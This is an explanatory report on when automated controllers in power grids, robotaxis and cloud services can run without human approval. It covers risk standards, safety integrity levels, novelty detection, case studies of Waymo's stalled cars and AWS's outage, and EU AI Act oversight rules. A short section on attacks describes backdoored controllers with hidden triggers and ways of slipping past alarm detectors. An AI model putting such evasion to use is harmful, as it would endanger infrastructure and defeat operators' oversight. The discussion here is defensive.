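HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice, whatever risk they estimate and however briefly the danger lasts. A machine needs its guard even if it runs for only a few minutes. A factory that runs unattended all night can't remove its safety fence just because people are rarely there.

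The gross disproportion test is being challenged in the nuclear industry. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, argues for asking instead what is proportionate after weighing several factors, a change the firm lobbied for. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. It was responding to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which also wanted ministers rather than individual regulators to set the national standard for tolerable risk. There is a good case for having ministers set the standard, because it is a political choice, but they also want to build reactors quickly, so they aren't neutral about where it should lie.

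### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between scattered deaths and a disaster. Suppose 10,000 people live around a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in a million chance a year of dying because of it. If the plant kills people one at a time, about one person dies each century. If the only danger is an accident that would kill all 10,000 at once, that accident happens about once in a million years. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same in both cases.

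Regulators use an FN-curve to treat these cases differently. It plots F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. For one point on the curve, HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

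A simple way to extend that point to other accidents is:

F(N) = F₀ × (N₀ ÷ N)^a

Here F₀ is 1 in 5,000, N₀ is 50, and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills 500 people is tolerated a tenth as often as one that kills 50, or 1 in 50,000 a year. If *a* is 2, it is tolerated only a hundredth as often, or 1 in 500,000. Setting *a* above 1 treats one big accident as worse than ten small ones with the same total deaths, and people disagree about whether it is worse.

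The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which it expects to finalise in December, sets a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths from radiation, including deaths years later. With *a* equal to 1, HSE's point would give a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 or more deaths, ten times as high.

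ONR grades smaller accidents in the same way. The draft allows at most one accident a year that gives people outside the site a radiation dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert. Each tenfold increase in dose cuts the limit tenfold, down to one in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 millisieverts.

An electricity distribution company could apply this pattern to mistaken disconnections, which rarely kill anybody. If it tolerates one a year that affects up to 1,000 homes, it might tolerate one every ten years that affects 10,000 and one every 100 years that affects 100,000. It would need 100 times as much failure-free testing for software that can disconnect 100,000 homes as for software that can disconnect only 1,000, so limiting how many homes the software can disconnect would save a great deal of testing. The company would have to choose its own starting point. HSE warns that its figure may not suit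 even other kinds of deadly accident, such as a burst dam.

A yearly limit on risk can also allow short periods of much higher risk. Suppose a plant hands control from one program to another once a year, and the handover takes an hour and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a fatal accident. If every hour of the year were that dangerous, the plant would have a fatal accident about every 2.3 years. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies only on averaging the risk over a longer period. A company could apply the same principle by putting an operator in the control room for the handover, even if the room can be unstaffed for the rest of the year.

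### Turning a tolerable rate into a requirement

Once a company has chosen a tolerable accident rate, its engineers can work out how reliable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The table follows a poster by PR electronics, which makes signal-processing equipment. The middle column applies to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and the right-hand column to those that act often or all the time.

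| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the requirement for a function that rarely acts follows from the tolerable accident rate and the demand rate (how often the function has to act to prevent an accident).

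allowed failure probability = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year

In the earlier examples, the controller and monitor let the transformer overheat once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Suppose that an overheated transformer would explode and kill a neighbour unless a separate relay disconnected it. The company decides to tolerate 0.00005 such accidents a year, or one every 20,000 years. This is half of HSE's limit for the public, which leaves the other half for the site's other dangers. The relay may therefore fail on at most 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005 of demands, or 1 in 2,000, which is level 3.

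| Tolerable accidents a year | Demands a year | Allowed failures per demand | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 | 4 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 0.000005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 4 |

In the second row, a new learned controller lets the transformer overheat every year instead of every ten years. The relay then has to meet level 4, which is so hard to achieve that engineers usually prefer to redesign the equipment. The last row shows the effect of higher stakes. If an explosion could kill more people and the company tolerates a tenth as many explosions, the relay again has to meet level 4.

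The level applies to the relay, so the learned controller doesn't need one. But the calculation still assumes that the controller overheats the transformer at most once in ten years, and somebody has to show that. By the rule of three, this takes 30 years of operation on one transformer, or one year on 30 similar transformers, without any overheating.

Meeting level 3 also takes more than a good relay. Suppose a relay develops a hidden fault once in a million hours on average, and a technician tests it every year. Any fault will have been there for half a year on average before the test finds it, so the chance that the relay fails when needed is:

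0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

This is only level 2. Testing every 1,000 hours (about six weeks) would reduce the figure to 0.0005. The company could instead install two relays, either of which can disconnect the transformer. If their faults are independent, the chance that both fail is (0.000001 × 8,760)² ÷ 3, or about 0.000026. But if one fault in ten disables both relays, the chance rises to about 0.00046, 18 times as high and only just good enough. Training material such as the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) therefore covers common-cause failures and imperfect tests.

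According to Ladkin (2008), HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. Even if a relay meets its required safety integrity level, the company may still have to reduce the risk further, for example if adding a second thermometer would cost very little.

### When approval is worth its cost

Mistakes in most operational decisions lose money but don't kill anyone, so a company can compare the cost of review with the cost of the errors it prevents. The two examples below use illustrative numbers. In both, the automated system makes a mistake in 1% of decisions, a reviewer reduces this to 0.6%, and each review costs $5.

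| | 10,000 stock reorders a year | 100 grid switching decisions a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one error | $200 | $5 million |
| Expected errors without review | 100 | 1 |
| Expected errors with review | 60 | 0.6 |
| Total cost without review | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Total cost with review | $62,000 | about $3 million |

Review triples the cost of the reorders, because the company spends $50,000 on reviewers to save $8,000 in errors. For the switching decisions, it saves about $2 million. In general, review pays if:

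reduction in error rate × cost of an error > cost of the review + cost of the delay

If review lowers the error rate by 0.4 percentage points and causes no delay, a $5 review is worthwhile once an error costs more than $1,250. For the switching decisions, where an error costs $5 million, review prevents an expected loss of 0.004 × $5 million = $20,000 per decision, so it is worthwhile unless the delay costs more than about $20,000.

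Delay can cost that much. Suppose each hour without power costs a home $20, and a reviewer takes five minutes. If 2,000 homes are waiting to be reconnected, the delay costs about $3,300 and review is still worthwhile. With 500,000 homes, it costs more than $800,000. A mistake would probably cost more too, but high stakes don't automatically make it better to ask a person first.

Reviewing every reorder would lose money, but reviewing only the most suspicious ones can make a small profit. Suppose an exception queue holds the 500 most suspicious orders, 5% of the total, and these contain half of the 100 errors. If reviewers again prevent 40% of the errors in the orders they check, they prevent 20 errors at $200 each, saving $4,000 for $2,500 of work.

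All of this depends on the reviewer reducing errors, which doesn't always happen. If review raised the error rate for switching from 1% to 1.2%, it would cost the company an extra $1 million a year, not counting the reviewers' pay. Review also becomes less valuable as the automation improves. If the system made only one mistake in 10,000 switching decisions and review still prevented 40% of mistakes, review would save $200 a decision instead of $20,000, and even a short delay could cancel the benefit.

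### What an average leaves out

A 1% chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $50,000. Treating the two as equivalent makes sense for a large company that makes thousands of similar decisions, because good and bad luck even out. But a single $5 million loss would end a firm with $3 million in the bank, leaving it no chance to make up the loss later. Deaths and some environmental damage are irreversible whatever the company's size, which is a reason to pay more than their expected cost to avoid them. HSE raises a related objection, that comparing costs and benefits alone sets no upper limit on risk.

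The total also leaves out how the harm is distributed. Suppose a program chooses which of 20 districts to disconnect when the grid is short of power, which happens ten times a year. If it always picks the district where an outage costs businesses least, the same people lose power ten times a year, though everyone benefits from the stable grid. Rotating the cuts would give each district one every two years, at a somewhat higher total cost. A limit on how much risk any one person may bear, like HSE's, prevents the most extreme cases of this. But HSE points out that such limits can also lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much.

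Expected cost also ignores whether errors happen together. Suppose a company has 1,000 substations, each with a 1% chance a year of wrongly disconnecting 2,000 homes. If the errors are independent, about ten substations make an error in a typical year, and repair crews can deal with them one by one. If all the substations run the same faulty program, nothing goes wrong in most years, but about once a century two million homes lose power at once. The average is 20,000 disconnected homes a year in both cases. In the second, there aren't enough crews, the neighbouring districts can't help, and restarting the grid may take much longer. A company that multiplies the cost of an error at one substation by 1,000 will miss this additional harm.

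### How safe should an unsupervised machine be?

People who accept all of these calculations can still disagree about the standard a machine should meet before it acts alone. One view is that it only has to be as safe as the people who do the job now. If human operators cause ten serious accidents a year and a machine would cause nine, each year of waiting for a better machine means one extra accident. It seems hard to justify that accident to its victims when a safer option was available.

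It is hard to know how safe current human practice is. Without a derailment rate for similar trains with drivers, nobody can tell whether Rio Tinto's driverless trains meet the standard. The average operator may be much worse than a well-trained one, and a company could meet the standard by comparing its machine with a badly run control room. A protection relay has no human equivalent to compare it with. Even a machine that matches people on average may concentrate its errors in one disastrous day, while people in different control rooms tend to make different mistakes at different times.

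That last problem is one of the best arguments for requiring a machine to be much safer than people, perhaps ten times. That margin also allows for errors in the evidence, since a machine that looks twice as safe in tests could be worse in service. It also fits how HSE treats the public, who face risks they didn't choose.

However, a stricter standard takes longer to prove. Suppose people make one dangerous error in 10,000 operations, and a company has 10,000 operations a year. By the rule of three, showing that a machine is no worse takes 30,000 operations without a dangerous error, or three years. Showing that it is ten times safer takes 30 years. If the machine really is ten times safer, people will make about 27 dangerous errors in the extra 27 years, about 24 more than the machine would have made.

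Strict standards can also become stricter over time. The UK government says this has happened in nuclear regulation, where guidance led to a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. That is less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that an average person in the UK receives each year from all sources. In the government's view, regulators end up imposing expensive improvements with no health benefit.

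A third position is that a person should approve every high-consequence action, however well the machine performs on average. Its supporters can point out that estimates of very rare disasters are unreliable, and that it is unwise to risk a city on an estimate nobody can check. A person may also know something that the model leaves out, and a clear rule is easier to enforce than a limit on probability.

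British planning policy has a rule of this type, although it concerns where to build rather than who decides. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test for the population around a proposed nuclear reactor. The test weights people by the dose they would receive in a hypothetical accident with no protective measures, and a site fails if the weighted total exceeds a limit. This gives developers certainty, but the nuclear industry dislikes the test, which is much less flexible than the other factors in the policy.

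The main weakness of mandatory approval is that failing to act can also have serious consequences. When a grid must shed load within seconds, waiting for approval risks a blackout. Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. A rule limited to single large actions would miss many small ones that add up to the same harm, but if it covers too many actions, the approver will have more requests than they can review.

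Mandatory approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, irreversible and slow enough for someone to investigate first, such as restoring a region after a blackout. Emergency load shedding happens too fast for that, so people can only approve the plan in advance. For frequent decisions with limited harm, matching a competent operator seems a reasonable minimum, and ALARP is a reason to reduce risk further where doing so costs little. The case for demanding much better than human performance is strongest when one program controls many sites, because it can make the same mistake at all of them at once, and human error rates were never measured under those conditions.

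## What should happen when conditions are new?

An accident rate applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured. Conditions can become unfamiliar in three ways. A proven system may encounter a new situation, such as a citywide power cut. A new technology may take over a familiar task, as when a learned controller replaced manual adjustments on the distillation column at Yokkaichi. Or conditions may change so slowly that no single day looks unusual.

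A system's good record is weak evidence of how it will handle new conditions, because the record probably doesn't include them. An event that happens once in 50 years on average has only about an 8% chance of occurring during a four-year record. Success in milder cases can also mislead. A pumping station may get through ten small floods by using its reserve pump, but a larger flood may submerge the reserve pump too.

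A new technology is easier to deal with when the task is familiar, because engineers can replay past cases and release the system in stages. They can use the old system's record to choose which conditions to test, but not to predict how the new system will respond.

To detect drift, software has to compare today's readings with a fixed reference. Suppose a thermometer's error grows by 0.1°C every week, so that it reads lower and lower, and an alarm sounds if its average reading changes by 0.5°C from one week to the next. The alarm will never sound for this fault, yet after a year the thermometer will read more than 5°C too low. Comparing it with a freshly calibrated thermometer would reveal the fault within five weeks. Frequent retraining can make drift harder to notice, because a model that learns from the latest readings will treat the wrong temperature as normal.

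### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The simplest detector is a range check. Engineers record the highest and lowest value of each reading during testing, and the software raises an alarm if a later reading falls outside that range. This is easy to verify, but it tests each reading separately. An outdoor temperature of 35°C and a low power reading from a building's chillers may each be within range, even though together they suggest that the chillers have failed.

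A second method measures how far a combination of readings lies from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, d. For two readings it is:

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the readings, expressed as standard deviations above or below their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the correlation between temperature and chiller power is 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, as on an ordinary hot day, d is about 2.1. If temperature is 2 above and power is 2 below, because the chillers have failed, d is about 8.9. An alarm set at 4 would sound in the second case but not the first.

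This alarm works less well with many readings. With 1,000 independent readings that follow bell curves, d² averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45 either way. A single reading 5 standard deviations from its mean raises d² by only about 24, so the alarm would probably miss it.

A third method, which Luo and colleagues used in their cooling controller, is to train several models and compare their predictions. Suppose five neural networks' predictions of the cooling a building needs range from 400 to 410 kW at 25°C, but from 600 to 900 kW at 42°C, which is hotter than any day in the records. The wider spread suggests that the predictions at 42°C are unreliable. But if the training data included no faulty chillers, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction when a chiller develops a fault.

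### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare. The share of alarms that are right is:

s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of states that are novel, s is the share of novel states that the detector catches, and f is the share of normal states that cause a false alarm. Suppose 1 state in 10,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of novel states but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal ones. A million states then include 100 novel ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 states produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1 in 106, are correct.

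If the detector checks the state every minute, staff receive about 15 false alarms a day and one correct alarm a week. At ten minutes each, the alarms take nearly two and a half hours a day. An employee who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right 105 times out of 106, and will probably soon learn to do so. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators and make them respond late or misread the situation.

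Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, as the table shows.

| False alarms in normal states | Alarms | Share that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15 a day | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 11 a week | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 2 a week | 1 in 2 |

The table keeps the detection rate for novel states at 95%, but in practice a less sensitive detector misses more of them. Another option is to raise an alarm only when two different detectors agree. If their errors were independent, they would catch 90% of novel states and raise false alarms in only 0.01% of normal ones. But a harmless oddity, such as a public holiday, could easily set off both.

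It is often better to have software respond to the alarm if a cautious response is cheap. Suppose running a controller cautiously costs €20 per alarm and prevents a loss of €10,000 when the alarm is right. With 1 correct alarm in 106, caution prevents an average loss of about €94 per alarm, a net saving of about €74, even though nearly all the alarms are false. Staff can then concentrate on alarms that persist. The calculation fails if caution becomes expensive when many machines are cautious at once, as happened in San Francisco.

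### Waymo's stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

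Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent the cars to park or return to their depots.

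The cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the driving software seems to have handled most of them well.

Waymo had too few people to answer its cars' requests for help. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for the company's global fleet, which Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put at more than 2,500 vehicles. That is enough staff when few cars need help. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 people can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with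 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new request waits nearly three minutes for someone to answer it. Stopped cars also block traffic, which may make other cars stop and ask for help.

Accounts differ on whether the phone network contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News says that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. The cause matters because hiring more remote staff wouldn't help cars that can't reach them.

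Either way, this was a common-cause failure, because the same power cut darkened the traffic lights and disrupted some of Waymo's own facilities, and all the cars ran software that responded to dark lights in the same way. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, adds that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing them could require moving cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff help each car separately.

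The case also shows how drift can combine with a new situation. Waymo's fleet had outgrown a procedure designed for its early days, but nobody could see the problem until a large power cut made many cars send requests for help at once. A detector in each car would have missed the surge, because a single dark traffic light was not a new condition. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often.

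Waymo therefore decided to rely less on human approval. That is sensible if the software is usually right, but with fewer human checks, a car will sometimes cross when a person would have told it to wait. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University quoted by Cyprus Mail, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

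Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that a city official spent nearly an hour on hold to Waymo, and that police helped move cars at at least four intersections. In SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), a city supervisor said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles heading to the substation. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had taken over and moved one of its cars.

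Changes made for one unfamiliar event may not help with the next. An alert for dark traffic lights, for example, is little use when the problem is a crowd. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again when more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor citing reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers "did not work as designed".

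### The empty address at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and software over the internet. Many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other programs find by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address system. The addresses change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the latest list into use. The copies work independently in separate groups of data centres.

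Late on 19 October 2025, this automation erased the addresses for DynamoDB in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then badly delayed.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor put the newest into use.
3. The delayed Enactor didn't repeat its check, so it replaced the newest list with its old one.
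4. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up, which deleted the old list because it was many versions out of date. The old list was now the one in use, so the address record became empty.

After that, none of the three Enactors could apply a new list. AWS had separated them so that if one failed, the others could continue. The separation would have helped if one group of data centres had lost power, but all three Enactors ran the same faulty software and updated the same record.

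The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after repairing some internal tools they needed.

A second failure followed when the system that manages AWS's physical servers, having lost track of many of them, tried to register those servers again. There were so many that each attempt expired before finishing, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the system, and by 5:28 a.m. it had registered every server. Other backlogs took longer to clear, and most services weren't back to normal until about 2:20 p.m.

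People were a much better backup at AWS than in San Francisco. AWS's specialists could study one central fault for nearly an hour and try several remedies, while Waymo's staff had to answer many separate questions at once as cars blocked the road. But the delay still caused hours of disruption for AWS's customers, and power grid operators could not have taken 50 minutes to diagnose a fault.

### Stop, hold, simplify or call somebody

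Once a system detects unfamiliar conditions, it needs a response that engineers chose beforehand. There are four common ones.

| Response | Works when | Can fail when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | everything can wait | others depend on the service |
| Hold the last safe setting | conditions change slowly | demand moves away from the setting |
| Switch to simpler rules | engineers have tested the rules in a wider range of conditions | the rules rely on a broken sensor |
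| Call a person | there is time and there are few calls | everyone needs help at once |

Stopping works for a conveyor because the parcels stay where they are and somebody can restart it later. On a power grid, customers keep using electricity, so stopping the generators would cause the blackout that the operator wants to prevent. A protection relay can still disconnect one faulty line, as long as the rest of the grid can carry its power.

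Holding the last setting is better for a grid, but only briefly. Suppose the dispatch program fails at 6 a.m., when demand is rising by 20 MW a minute. After five minutes, generation targets are 100 MW too low, which the automatic reserves can probably cover. After an hour, the targets are 1,200 MW too low. Before then, a simpler program could take over and follow a schedule based on the previous day's demand while operators look for the fault. This combines three of the responses, and holding the setting and then switching to the simpler program gives the operators time to think.

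Whether stopping is safe also depends on how many machines stop at once. One robotaxi waiting at an intersection is a nuisance, but dozens can keep fire engines from reaching a fire. Engineers should therefore ask what would happen if every unit went into its safe state in the same minute.

Holding would probably have been the right response for AWS. A rule against replacing a working list with an empty one could have kept DynamoDB reachable while engineers investigated. AWS plans to add protections against incorrect lists before it turns the automation back on.

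Fallbacks can also fail because they were designed for a different symptom. During the outage, AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as designed. It could also bypass the account-information system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Tests should therefore include components that return wrong answers as well as components that stop responding.

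### When an attacker creates the unfamiliar conditions

Cyberattackers create new conditions on purpose. Engineers can estimate how often storms occur and sensors break, but an attacker can look for the input that a controller handles worst and send it repeatedly. A million hours without an accident may not include that input, so they are poor evidence of how the controller would respond to it.

Attackers can also tamper with the controller before it goes into service. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, they can corrupt its training data or plant a backdoor, so that the controller appears to work normally until it encounters a hidden trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain that trigger.

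Detectors offer limited protection against an attacker who knows how they work. Suppose an alarm sounds if the reported charge of a grid battery changes by more than 2 percentage points in a minute. An attacker who adds 1 point of error each minute can make the reading wrong by 30 points in half an hour. Attackers can also replay old, normal readings while they change the equipment. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did this at an Iranian uranium plant.

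Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the target, and some groups are collecting it. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that attackers have copied configuration files and alarm data from industrial sites to learn how to disrupt them. In December 2025, a group called ELECTRUM attacked distributed energy sites in Poland, including systems that manage renewable power. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial sites, so he has an interest in stressing the threat. But his advice to keep the ability to operate without AI is still sound, and following it would also help if an AI supplier went out of business.

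Choosing a fallback is harder during an attack. Holding the last setting is dangerous if the attacker chose it. A simpler controller, or an operator watching a screen, may act on readings the attacker has falsified. The fallback therefore needs limits that nobody can change remotely and at least one source of information outside the compromised network, such as a gauge that somebody can read on site. Investigators also need records that the attacker can't alter, or they may never learn what happened.

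### Do people cope better with surprises?

Sharma and Pursiainen believe that some crises will exceed what a trained system can handle, even with better technology. When such a system has no adequate rules for the conditions it faces, it may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Electricity and communications networks often spread the failure.

Sharma and Pursiainen accept that people also perform badly in crises. Stress and too much information lead people to make more mistakes, focus more narrowly and tolerate less complexity. Even so, Sharma and Pursiainen think people are better at interpreting an unfamiliar situation, weighing moral questions and improvising.

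The AWS outage supports the case for human improvisation. The automation couldn't repair its own record, and engineers dealt with the server backlog without a procedure, but they had hours to do it. In the Iberian blackout, the main cascade took less than half a minute, and human flexibility could not have helped once it had started.

Their argument is a convincing reason not to leave a trained controller alone in a crisis, but it doesn't show that a person should approve each action, especially if the approvals would pile up as they did in San Francisco. Some protections, such as a relay with its own thermometer, work without any understanding of the crisis. People are more useful for the slower decisions that follow, such as which hospital should get power first or whether to abandon the usual plan.

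### When to let the system run alone again

Autonomy shouldn't be restored just because an unfamiliar event has ended. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In November, three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, so the earlier corrections had evidently not been enough. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways until it shows that its corrections work, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

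AWS restored two automatic systems at different speeds. One had been taking healthy equipment out of service because newly started servers failed health checks until their network settings arrived. Engineers switched it off during the outage and back on the same afternoon, once the servers had recovered. The address automation was itself defective, so AWS disabled it worldwide until engineers could fix it. It was reasonable to treat the two systems differently, although the first would also have been safer with a cap on how much capacity it can remove, which AWS later decided to add.

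A company could use the following rule. The system stays on its fallback until all of these conditions hold:

- Measurements are back inside the operating envelope, and people have checked the important ones independently.
- Engineers can explain the event well enough to reproduce it in a simulation or on a test rig.
- The corrected system handles the reproduced event and harsher versions of it, such as a power cut with twice as many cars.
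- The fallback works again and has enough staff, in case the event recurs.
- Somebody who gains nothing from an early restart has reviewed the evidence.

The system should then return to operation at a small scale and gain more freedom as its new record grows. If the same kind of event happens again after a correction, the engineers' explanation was probably incomplete, and the system should go back to an earlier stage than it did the first time.

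If nobody can find the cause, the company should treat those conditions as outside the operating envelope and let the system run alone only if a detector can recognise them early enough for the fallback to work. With a stock-ordering program, staff might place orders manually for a few days after any unusual week. A controller that could black out a city should stay under human control until somebody can explain what happened.

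## What do law and official guidance require?

A company with good evidence that a system can run alone still has to check that the law allows it, which it usually does. European and American rules seldom require a person to approve each action an infrastructure controller takes. They more often require trained staff, a way to stop the system, an outside assessment or a written plan for managing the risks. The company that runs the system normally answers to the regulator for the system's actions, and the supplier may too.

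### Which infrastructure systems the EU calls high-risk

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has detailed safety rules for "high-risk" systems. RTR, an Austrian communications regulator, explains that AI in infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This list, in Annex III of the Act, doesn't include warehouses or shops, so software that reorders their stock isn't high-risk on this ground.

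An ordinary protection relay isn't AI under the Act, because engineers wrote all of its rules. Optimisation programs are harder to classify. In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and added a list of AI types for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One entry covers systems based on "search and optimisation". RTE's NAZA controllers choose their actions by optimisation, so RTE can't assume that the Act excludes them.

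The Omnibus also clarified that a component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant only for optimisation, efficiency or convenience has no safety function, but its failure may still be dangerous. For example, a learned controller for transformers that is sold purely as a way to save money might still count as a safety component if a mistake could overheat a transformer and start a fire.

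*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the EU's draft guidelines on this category as a "narrow gateway". The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers to the same draft, gives examples of systems inside and outside the category.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| adjusts traffic lights to suit the traffic | analyses traffic without changing the lights |
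| measures pressure in drinking-water pipes | predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance |
| controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | forecasts electricity demand |
| finds abnormal grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | warns a grid control room of a likely outage |

The Commission's examples aren't always consistent. It treats software that finds abnormal grid data as high-risk when the software supports decisions about critical functions, but not when a human operator checks the results and uses them only as additional information for a decision. Using such software to decide whether to shut down a line seems to fit both descriptions.

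Most of the excluded systems only advise people. One forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability, but finds no direct link to harm. A company may therefore be able to keep a system outside the high-risk rules by having a person act on its advice. That is reasonable if the person really checks the advice, but much less so if they accept nearly all of it.

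### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
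- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The company that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this requires the system to wait for approval, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. The same article is stricter about AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, because at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for electricity or water.

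Article 14 is harder to apply to very fast systems. If an AI system disconnected customers within half a second to save the grid, nobody could override it in time. The Act requires oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so it may be enough for people to set limits beforehand and be able to switch the system off. No court has tested that reading, because the rule doesn't apply yet. Load shedding also has no safe state for a stop button to trigger, so the provider would probably have to design a switch that returns control to ordinary relays.

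### The new dates

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, including those in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. They were originally due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

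If a supplier sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new rules, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This means companies don't have to replace working equipment, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old controller unchanged when a new design would be safer. Suppliers of learned controllers will have to work out when retraining counts as a significant change.

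### Machines that learn

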